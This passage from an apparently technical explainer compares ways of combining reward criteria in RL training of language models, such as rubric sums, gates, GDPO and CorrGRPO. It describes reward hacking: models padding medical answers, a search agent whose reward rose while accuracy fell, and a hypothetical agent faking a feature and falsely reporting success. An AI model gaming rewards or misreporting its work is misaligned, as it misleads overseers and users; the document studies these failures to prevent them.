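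### Medical advice

Rubrics for medical questions are a harder case because they often contain about 30 criteria, and no single one is always primary. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such rubrics and measured two qualities of its answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench under criteria specific to each question, similar to those rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

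Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers could see the cause before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. When the criteria were added up, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore omit its key advice, mention one more item and earn a higher reward.

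Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent case, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". The judge gives one verdict per group, and a group adds its weight to the reward only if the answer meets all its requirements and the failure clause does not apply. An answer can still make up for failing one group by passing others.

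The table compares ProRubric with the alternatives. Most figures are averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
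| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, which is good evidence that the way of combining them matters. Length was not the main cause of the loss, since cutting answers by 42% barely changed their appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, ignoring formatting and penalising needless tests did not help either.

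The improvement did not depend on strict conditions, however. Partial credit within groups did about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts. A single overall score, where the judge reads the whole checklist and no criterion acts as a condition, matched ProRubric. In all the better rules, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the score on its own, so a response gains little by naming one more item. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with an overall score.

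ProRubric's 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 updates, while under ProRubric it was still 50.3. By update 300, the figures were 23.8 and 35.3, so grouping slowed the decline but did not stop it. Two judge models also compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric, with opposite results. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric-trained model's answers in about 67% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

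A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model, limited the damage more than grouping did. With a strong penalty, appropriateness was 49.3 under the sum and 53.6 under ProRubric, but coverage was only 28.4 for both. The study concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. This seems too pessimistic about combining the penalty with grouping. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. It scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum under the same penalty.

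Imitation did better still. When the researchers trained the model to copy a published set of answers, each chosen as the best of six using a rubric, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But the model did worse elsewhere, including a drop of 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions. Rubrics can apparently be used to select good answers without the damage caused by training against them directly.

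### Where sums do less harm

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. They scored 200 answers in each field on four general criteria: whether the answer addressed the main request first, suited the user, left out unnecessary material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
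|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Part of the difference comes from what the rubrics reward. In medicine, mentioning an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real content that the user had not requested. In science, such mentions earned nothing on average, because the criteria required work such as derivations. But in all four fields, the summed score rewarded relevant material that no criterion required, so a policy could still earn more by giving longer answers. The study does not explain why writing improved.

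In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, neither change recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, so rewriting the criteria mattered there. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria. With only four fields, the researchers could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form.

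The harm from using a sum also depends on how much the designer values completeness. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers to science questions, it chose the sum-trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, even though it had marked that model down for unnecessary material. GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's answer. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of a research question, the sum did slightly better than ProRubric for both model sizes. A sum suits such a task because each additional point has some value whether or not the answer includes the others.

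### Tool calls, length and search

The parts of a tool call depend on one another much more. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained an assistant for financial advisers that looks up portfolios, funds and market data. One part of the reward multiplies three scores: whether every tool the agent names exists, what share of the required tools it uses, and how accurate its inputs are. Accurate inputs are useless if the tool does not exist, but they would still raise the reward if the scores were added. With multiplication, the assistant had a tool error rate of 15% and completed 88% of tasks. With addition, the figures were 22% and 80%, slightly worse than the 21% and 82% from a plain pass/fail reward. The evidence comes from one author, and other researchers cannot check it because the benchmark of 500 queries is private.

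Multiplication can also control length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, and the rule also works when $R$ is graded, where a yes-or-no gate would need an arbitrary threshold. When the researchers added a bonus for brevity instead, answers shortened quickly and the task reward fell, whatever weight they gave the bonus.

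Their comparison also shows that making correctness a condition does not always protect accuracy. Another method subtracts a length penalty of at most 0.2, and only from correct answers, so every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one. Yet its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was only 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for training without length control and 88.7% for the multiplied reward. Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the loss to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier problems. On such problems, all the answers in a group may be correct, in which case only their lengths affect training. The same is true of the multiplied reward, so its better result must depend on how it measures and scales length.

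Some evidence also comes from the model that raised its reward for good conduct by getting worse at its task, a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. When it trained on correctness alone, it stopped improving before it reached the level of a smaller published agent, partly because a limit on turns cut it off on questions that needed several searches. The developer then added four terms to the correctness score: a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supported, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

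Around update 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. By update 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The developer dates the split between reward and accuracy to update 1,302, when the run broke down, but it had begun at least 300 updates earlier. Doubling the length limit did not prevent another breakdown.

The developer stopped the hacking by replacing the sum with a smooth gate:

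$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,A,$$

where $F$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the correct one, $A$ is the total of the four other terms and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one that scores half, and 0.73 for a fully correct one.

In further runs, rewarding only correctness led to collapse and excessive searching. Without the gate, the agent declined but didn't collapse, and a gate of constant strength did worse. The developer never completed the runs that removed one term at a time, so we don't know which of the four terms mattered. These are one person's small-scale experiments, and the measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the fall in accuracy that revealed the hacking.

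Some rubrics have more complicated dependencies than a single gate can express. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method from Lv and colleagues, who draw a graph of which criteria are prerequisites for others. An answer gets no credit for a step if it missed that step's prerequisites. In the repository example, the graph could make a short change (S) count only if the feature works (N), while leaving the truthful report (H) independent. However, someone has to annotate these relations, whereas ProRubric needs only a plain list.

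### How strict should the conditions be?

Rules that require an agent to meet every criterion at once have given conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that using the lowest criterion score as the reward was as harmful as adding the scores up in most of their tests on Qwen models. But multiplying the scores worked better than adding them in Liu's work, and putting all the medical criteria in a single group matched ProRubric on appropriateness.

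The explanation may be how each rule treats work that succeeds at the main task but misses an extra. Under the minimum, a correct but long solution earned nothing, so training did not reinforce it. Liu's three scores all measure the main task, and two of them give partial credit, so a nearly correct set of tool calls still earns some reward. In the medical study, the judge read a rewritten summary of the rubric without having to mark about 30 criteria separately, so it may have been less strict than a true minimum. A designer can therefore require several criteria together if they are all necessary parts of the task. For optional qualities like brevity, it is safer to give a smaller reward when the work meets only the main criterion.

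Researchers also disagree about what causes the damage in medical training. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to qualities that the rubric omits, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The evidence supports both explanations. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points. That criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to ProRubric raised ProRubric's score from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two remedies seem to fix largely different problems, though 11 points of the loss remain. But the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so appropriateness is no longer a fully independent measure in this test.

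Ryu and colleagues found that adding two general criteria to a medical rubric made almost no difference. The weights may explain the contrast with the later experiment, in which the added criterion carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as all the original criteria together.

### When a gate is easy to pass or seldom opens

A gate on the wrong criterion can do more harm than a sum. If the designer in the two-criterion example gates on brevity instead of correctness, the easy way averages 0.55 and the hard way 0.10, a far wider gap than under the sum. Li and colleagues' method for choosing the gate picked correctness in every experiment, because training on the secondary criterion alone changed the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as much as training on correctness alone. But their secondary criteria had obvious shortcuts. The method relies on at least one criterion having no shortcut,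 and with a flawed test suite that might not be true, without the designer knowing.

Groups create a similar risk when a judge decides whether they are satisfied. Each of ProRubric's groups combines several requirements, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges most often gave undeserved credit on criteria of that kind. If the judge makes a single mistake, it can award the weight of the whole group. The medical study suggests that long lists of technical requirements overburdened the judge in science, which would explain why grouping the criteria in their original wording achieved so little there.

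A policy learns almost nothing from a reward whose conditions it almost never meets, but training can still work when the success rate starts low. Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model initially solved about 5% of problems per attempt. If all problems were equally hard, about a third of the sets of eight attempts would contain a correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one set in a hundred would. Stricter conditions can leave the policy with less to learn from. When all the criteria in the medical rubric formed a single group, about two thirds of the sets of rollouts received identical rewards, and coverage was lower than when the criteria were split into several groups.

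A gate can also cancel a penalty where the designer most needs it. In the search agent's reward, the penalties for wasted searches are inside the gated term, so an agent that searches 20 times and then gives a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for the searches. In the repository example, a gate on N makes the reward 0 when the new feature doesn't work, whether the agent admits this or claims success, although a truthful report matters most when the work has failed.

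The designer can avoid this by keeping H outside the gate and subtracting 1 for any untruthful report, whether or not the feature works. A failed attempt then earns 0 with an honest report and −1 with a false one. Faking the export and presenting it as working, which averaged 0.77 under the gate on N, now averages about −0.24, while an honest attempt still averages 0.26 if the judge makes no mistakes. The penalty doesn't apply when the agent admits the fake, so the designer still needs tests for N that are hard to fake.

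## Why do weights behave differently in training than on paper?

A weight sets how much reward a criterion earns, but GRPO trains on advantages, which measure how many standard deviations each reward is from its group's mean. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A weight therefore matters only relative to the other reward differences between rollouts in the group, which vary from task to task.

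### When meeting two criteria counts the same as meeting one

Suppose a group has two rollouts, and criteria N and E are worth 1 point each. The first rollout meets neither criterion and the second meets only N. The rewards are 0 and 1, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. In another group, the first rollout meets neither criterion and the second meets both. The rewards are 0 and 2, and their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. Training reinforces the better rollout equally strongly in both groups, although it met twice as many criteria in the second group.

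Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail criteria can have six different pairs of totals, but every unequal pair produces the same training signal and every equal pair produces none. The problem mainly affects comparisons between groups. If a group contains totals of 0, 1 and 2, the rollout with 2 still gets the largest advantage.

### Criteria that vary more count for more

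Within a group, a criterion affects the advantages only if some rollouts meet it and others don't. One way to measure its influence is its share of the variation in the reward:

$$s_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_k c_k,\ R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}.$$

The shares add up to 1. If the criteria are independent and a fraction $p_k$ of rollouts meets criterion $k$, the numerator is $w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$, which is largest when half the rollouts meet the criterion. The table applies this to honest attempts under the weighted sum from the repository example. It covers both the spreadsheet export and the harder feature, where honest attempts meet N only 2% of the time.

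| Criterion | Weight | Share of variation, spreadsheet export | Share of variation, harder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, feature works | 0.40 | 63% | 14% |
| E, existing tests pass | 0.30 | 27% | 62% |
| S, change is short | 0.15 | 10% | 24% |
| H, report is truthful | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

On the harder feature, the agent learns mostly to avoid breaking existing tests, and the length of the change matters more than whether the feature works. H has no influence on either task because every honest attempt meets it. It would regain influence once some rollouts contained false reports.

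A graded score that runs from −3 to 3 can also vary much more than a score that runs from 0 to 1. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that high-variance reward components can dominate the advantage even when the others have substantial weights.

### When a small weight acts like a large one

Suppose the feature is so hard that none of eight rollouts meets N, and two of them meet a secondary criterion with a weight of $w$. The rewards are $w$ for those two and 0 for the others. In general, if $K$ of $G$ rollouts meet the secondary criterion, the advantage of each is

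$$\frac{w - wK/G}{w\sqrt{K(G-K)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-K}{K}}.$$

The weight $w$ cancels out, so with $K = 2$ and $G = 8$, the two rollouts get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58 whether $w$ is 0.5 or 0.001. These are the same values as if two of the eight had built the feature.

The cancellation helps explain why giving correctness nine times the weight of brevity did not protect it in the experiments by Li and colleagues. They also calculated how small the secondary weight must be for the hard way of working to win in their two-criterion model when no response can meet both criteria. When the hard way succeeded at least 75% of the time, any secondary weight below the primary one was small enough. When it succeeded 20% of the time or less, even a thousandth of the primary weight was too much. Without the division by the standard deviation, the secondary weight only has to be below the primary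 weight multiplied by the hard way's success rate, which at 20% is a fifth of the primary weight.

The same thing happens when every rollout succeeds. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses a bonus too small to make a rejected answer outrank an accepted one. But if all answers in a group earn the same answer reward, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and the size of its weight almost cancels out.

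### Leaving out the division

If GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5 and rewards of 0 and 2 give ±1, so a small weight stays small. Criteria whose scores vary more still affect the advantage more. Experiments have given mixed results on whether skipping the division is an improvement.

Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the division on tool calling, with one score from −3 to 3 for making the right calls and another of 0 or 1 for using the required format. The model learned to make better calls, but none of its test outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. But *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that leaving out the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards with graded rewards for open-ended tasks. It argues that rewards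 of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect a much larger difference in quality than 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and that the division hides this.

Both results make sense if the division helps when the small differences it amplifies reflect a requirement the agent has yet to learn, and hurts when they reflect a distraction or noise. In the tool-calling task, the division strengthened groups whose rollouts differed only in format. Without it, those groups probably had too little influence for the agent to learn the format.

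### GDPO: normalising each criterion separately

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, propose a different order of operations. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) has three steps:

1. For each criterion, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives $z_{ik}$ for rollout $i$ and criterion $k$.
2. Add the results with the designer's weights: $S_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}$.
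3. Subtract the mean of $S_i$ over the whole batch, which contains many tasks, and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

With two rollouts and equal weights, a rollout now gets +1 before the batch step if it beats the other on one criterion, and +2 if it beats the other on two. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds criteria. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training occasionally failed to converge.

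The GDPO paper compares GDPO with GRPO on several models. The tool-calling results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard are averages over five training runs per model. The mathematics runs used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
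| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME responses too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME responses too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
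| Qwen3 4B, AIME responses too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO did better than GRPO for all three models, but all three were less accurate than before training. Under both methods, the smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 updates while its correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy. On easier mathematics tests the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

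On programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model earned rewards for the share of tests passed and for short responses that passed them all. GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks, with about the same number of overlong responses. When a third reward penalised code that crashed, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong responses.

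GDPO alone did not make the weights reliable. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points under either GDPO or GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. When rewards differ greatly in difficulty, they recommend granting the easy one only if the model has earned the hard one. With the length reward conditional on a correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME under GDPO, higher than before training, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. Under GRPO, the same change gave a score of 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses too long. Changing the weight on length had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional.

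### What adding first throws away

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument for GDPO to graded scores. They train models to write image captions and score each caption on the accuracy of its claims, its coverage of a reference caption and the quality of its language. If GRPO adds these scores before normalising, a caption's advantage within a set of competing captions depends only on its total. An accurate caption that leaves out half the picture gets the same advantage as a complete one full of errors if their totals match. Normalising each score separately can give the two captions different advantages.

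For example, suppose N and S have equal weights and, of four rollouts, one meets only N, two meet only S, and one meets neither. Under GRPO, the three rollouts that meet a criterion all get +0.58. Under GDPO, before the batch step, the rollout that meets N gets +0.73 and the two that meet S get +0.42. GDPO gives more credit for N because fewer rollouts met it.

But it is sometimes right to treat equal totals equally. A designer who gives N and S the same weight is saying that one is worth as much as the other. GDPO in effect divides each weight by the criterion's standard deviation in the group, so the relative value of N and S depends on how the group happened to perform. That suits a designer who wants each criterion to have a fixed amount of influence, but not one who chose the weights to reflect what each result is worth.

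GDPO also can't always recover the training signal that is lost when the criteria's scores are added together. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts, where the first two meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. Every total is 1, so all of GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are zero too, as the algebra in Li and colleagues' proofs shows, although Liu and colleagues write that they would be nonzero. Each rollout meets exactly one criterion, so the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel. The designer has to choose unequal weights to get a signal from this group.

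### CorrGRPO: changing only the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the designer's sum and change what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum depends on how much each part varies and on how the parts move together:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \sum_l \sigma_l^2 + 2\sum_{l<m} \sigma_l \sigma_m \rho_{lm},$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of component $l$, including its weight, and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between components $l$ and $m$. A component with a large scale can dominate this expression. In Hu and colleagues' example with three components, one of them accounts for 91% of the total, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

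$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

Each component that varies adds 1 plus its correlations with the others to the sum under the root, and a component that doesn't vary adds nothing.

The next table compares the methods on small groups like those above. Each entry is the advantage of the better rollouts, before GDPO's batch step. Only comparisons within a column matter, because a designer can rescale a whole column by changing the learning rate.

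| Group | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rollouts, totals 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two rollouts, totals 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two of eight meet only N, weight 0.9 | 1.73 | 0.675 | 1.56 | 0.675 |
| Two of eight meet only S, weight 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 | 0.17 | 0.075 |

CorrGRPO keeps the effect of a small weight small when no other criterion varies. It still treats totals of 1 and 2 alike in a group of two, because two criteria that rise together double both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage. Hu and colleagues note that CorrGRPO multiplies every GRPO advantage within a group by the same number. Criteria that vary more therefore still dominate their group, and any benefit must come from changing how much each group counts.

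Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven reward components. They reported that the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average pass rate on four benchmarks of 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. At the other three sizes, CorrGRPO also had the highest average, and GDPO's was nearly the same as GRPO's. On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 1.8 to 2.7 points.

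They also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tool calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for this, the smallest model's combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% under GRPO to 89.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.6, so the smallest model's gain may not be typical.

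### When separate normalisation fails

Normalising each criterion separately does not stop an easy one from dominating. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which resembles GDPO with equal weights and no batch step, and the model collapsed into nine-token guesses, as it did under a plain sum. Their calculations suggest that this happens because separate normalisation gives rare successes extra credit. When most rollouts use the hard way, the occasional easy response gets this credit because it is one of the few to meet the secondary criterion.

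Even a reward that is conditional on success can lower performance on some tasks. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. Each task had a main score and an extra reward for short responses, which could not raise a failing response's total above its main score. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 7.9 points lower on mathematics with the extra rewards than without them, but 5.3 points higher on writing.

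Part of the explanation is that when every answer to a mathematics problem is correct, GDPO scales up any difference in length, however small. In Leng and colleagues' example, one of eight correct answers has a length score 0.01 below the rest and gets −2.47 before the batch step. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. Towards the end of training, 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates consisted entirely of correct answers.

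Their remedy, CONCUR, adjusts the normalised length scores as little as possible so that they never favour a response with a lower main score. In its default form, it also gives equal length scores to all responses with a perfect main score. Its average over 15 benchmarks was more than four points higher than GDPO's on each of three models. But it put less pressure on responses to be short, and correct mathematics answers scored lower on length than before training. In their tests, GRPO also had a higher average than GDPO on two of the three models, which casts doubt on GDPO's general advantage.

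Verma (2026), the developer of the Wikipedia search agent, reports a more complete failure in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma normalised each of the agent's five reward components separately and then combined them, calling this method GDPO but distinguishing it from NVIDIA's method of the same name. None of the four versions beat the gated reward. G1 used the original five components and failed, G2 crashed or became unstable, G3 ran out of memory at around update 213 without having learned anything, and G4 had learned nothing by about update 250.

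Verma's explanation is that the components were not independent. An agent that searches more tends to answer better but also costs more, so the signals for correctness and cost partly cancel. After separate normalisation, the cost signal can be as strong as the correctness signal, even if the designer meant it to be minor. The gate had already made the other components depend on correctness, so there was little left for the new method to fix. Verma calls the result a "clean negative", but the evidence is weaker than that, since the book gives no best score for G1 and two of the other runs had technical problems. The runs still support the book's advice to use a correctness gate instead.

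### Measuring which component drives decisions

Researchers working on games and robots faced a similar problem before language models were trained with these rewards. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) build on methods that teach an agent to predict the total future reward of each action. They train a separate prediction $Q_k$ for each reward component and recover the total as $Q = \sum_k w_k Q_k$. They measure a component's influence as the distance between the policy's next update with all the components and its next update without that component.

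A component can make up most of the reward but have almost no influence on what the agent learns if the agent receives it regardless of its actions. A component's influence can also change as the agent learns or as its situation changes. In a simulated moon landing, the penalty for crashing mattered most at first and less later, while the reward for a successful landing had little effect early on. In a walking task, the reward for moving forward had the most influence until the robot was about to fall into a pit, when the penalty for falling mattered more.

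Learning several predictions is harder than learning one, and a simple version of the method performed worse than ordinary training. With two corrections, it matched ordinary training and sometimes did better. GRPO doesn't make these predictions, but a designer can apply the same test to its advantages by recalculating them without one criterion. If the advantages barely change, the agent is learning almost nothing from that criterion.

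### Setting weights and checking them

Many designers set weights by hand. Hu and colleagues' coding reward gives 0.60 for passing all the tests, 0.30 for resembling the reference program's structure, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed and 0.05 for each of three basic checks. A sweep, which repeats training with several values, gives more information but takes more compute. If the runs are short, a sweep can make a weight look safe when it only delays a collapse, as a lower weight did in Li and colleagues' sweep.

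Other designers let the weights change during training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO and gradually increases the influence of one reward. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly phased in components that had discouraged exploration. Automatic methods can adjust weights according to how much each score varies, or give more weight to tasks where the model is weak. Leng and colleagues tested one method of each kind, and both had averages within three points of GDPO's.

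A designer can estimate the effective weights before training with any method. A few hundred rollouts from the untrained model are enough to roughly calculate each criterion's share $s_k$ within each group, leaving out groups where all the rewards are equal. For GRPO, the average of these shares shows how much of the signal comes from each criterion. If S has a weight of 0.15 but an average share of 0.5, half the training signal comes from S. The designer should repeat the calculation during training, because the shares change with the policy's success rates.

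The average can hide groups in which the main criterion doesn't vary, so it helps to record how common these groups are and which criteria determine their advantages. Leng and colleagues also track the cosine similarity between the final advantages and the main score, which is 1 when they agree perfectly. Late in training on writing, it was at most 0.76 under GDPO and at least 0.92 under CONCUR. A falling value means other criteria increasingly determine what the policy learns.

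Problems can appear in the agent's behaviour before they appear in the reward. In the search agent's failed runs, the number of search steps per task rose sharply about 15 updates before the reward fell. Verma recommends saving the model and intervening when this number exceeds about 1.5 times its usual level, but this threshold is based only on those runs.

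## How do sparse criteria affect the speed of learning?

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group, whatever weights are used. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) calls such groups silent. Strict rules for combining criteria make rewards rarer, so they usually make silent groups more common.

### The chance of a silent group

Suppose a reward is either 0 or 1, and each of the $G$ rollouts in a group earns it with probability $q$, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability $q^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-q)^G$. The group is silent only in these two cases, so

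$$P(\text{silent}) = q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

| Success rate $q$ | Silent groups, $G = 8$ | Silent groups, $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |

Some developers told Epoch AI that they want a minimum success rate of 2% or 3%. Even at those rates, about four fifths of groups of eight attempts contain no successes and so provide no learning signal. Larger groups are more likely to include a success, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much computation to generate as a group of eight.

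Sha and colleagues prove that the squared advantages have the same sum in every group that contains both successes and failures, whether one rollout succeeds or half of them do. A hard task therefore gives a signal less often than a moderate one, but the signal is just as large when it does.

An average success rate can understate how many groups of attempts contain no successes. If every task has a success rate of 12%, about 36% of groups of eight contain none. If half the tasks have a rate of 24% and the rest are impossible, the average is still 12%, but about 56% of groups contain none.

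Requiring every criterion can push $q$ very low. Suppose a task has eight independent criteria and the agent meets each one 70% of the time. It meets all eight in $0.7^8$, or 5.8%, of rollouts. If only those rollouts earn a reward, about 62% of groups of eight rollouts are silent. This is close to the two thirds in the medical study when all the criteria formed a single group. If the reward is instead the number of criteria met, fewer than one group of rollouts in 10,000 is silent. The problem is milder when rollouts that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. If the same 70% of rollouts met all eight, only 6% of groups would be silent when the reward requires every criterion.

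In the repository example, an honest attempt at the spreadsheet export meets all four criteria 12% of the time, so about 36% of groups are silent if all four must hold. With a gate on N alone, a group is almost never silent unless all eight attempts miss N, which happens about 6% of the time. On the harder feature, where attempts meet N only 2% of the time, 85% of groups are silent with the gate and 94% if all four must hold. A gate therefore helps when the reward is too strict about extras, but helps little when the main task is too hard.

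### What silent groups cost

Silent groups clearly waste computation, but it is less clear how much they limit what the policy finally learns. *ThinkPrior* avoids many of them by having a smaller model attempt each problem before training begins. It uses the results to choose problems that are likely to produce both successes and failures. Sha and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 250 problems and 60 updates:

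| Method | Silent groups in first 10 updates | Rollouts generated per update | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of problems | 38% | 64 | 54.5% |
| ThinkPrior | 14% | 64 | 56.1% |
| DAPO | 36% | about 138 | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with DAPO | 16% | about 123 | 60.5% |

DAPO is a training method that discards silent groups and generates more until the batch is full. It reached higher accuracy in the same number of updates but needed about twice as many rollouts. In a larger comparison, with sixteen runs per method, the difficulty estimates cut early silent groups by 55%. Accuracy changed by less than a point, which could be due to chance. These short runs suggest that a full batch of useful groups speeds up learning, but fewer silent groups don't guarantee a better model.

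*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong correlation, −0.86, between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. But a better model fails fewer problems, so we would expect this correlation even if failing every rollout on a problem did not harm learning.

### Partial credit with a gate: the Surge AI study

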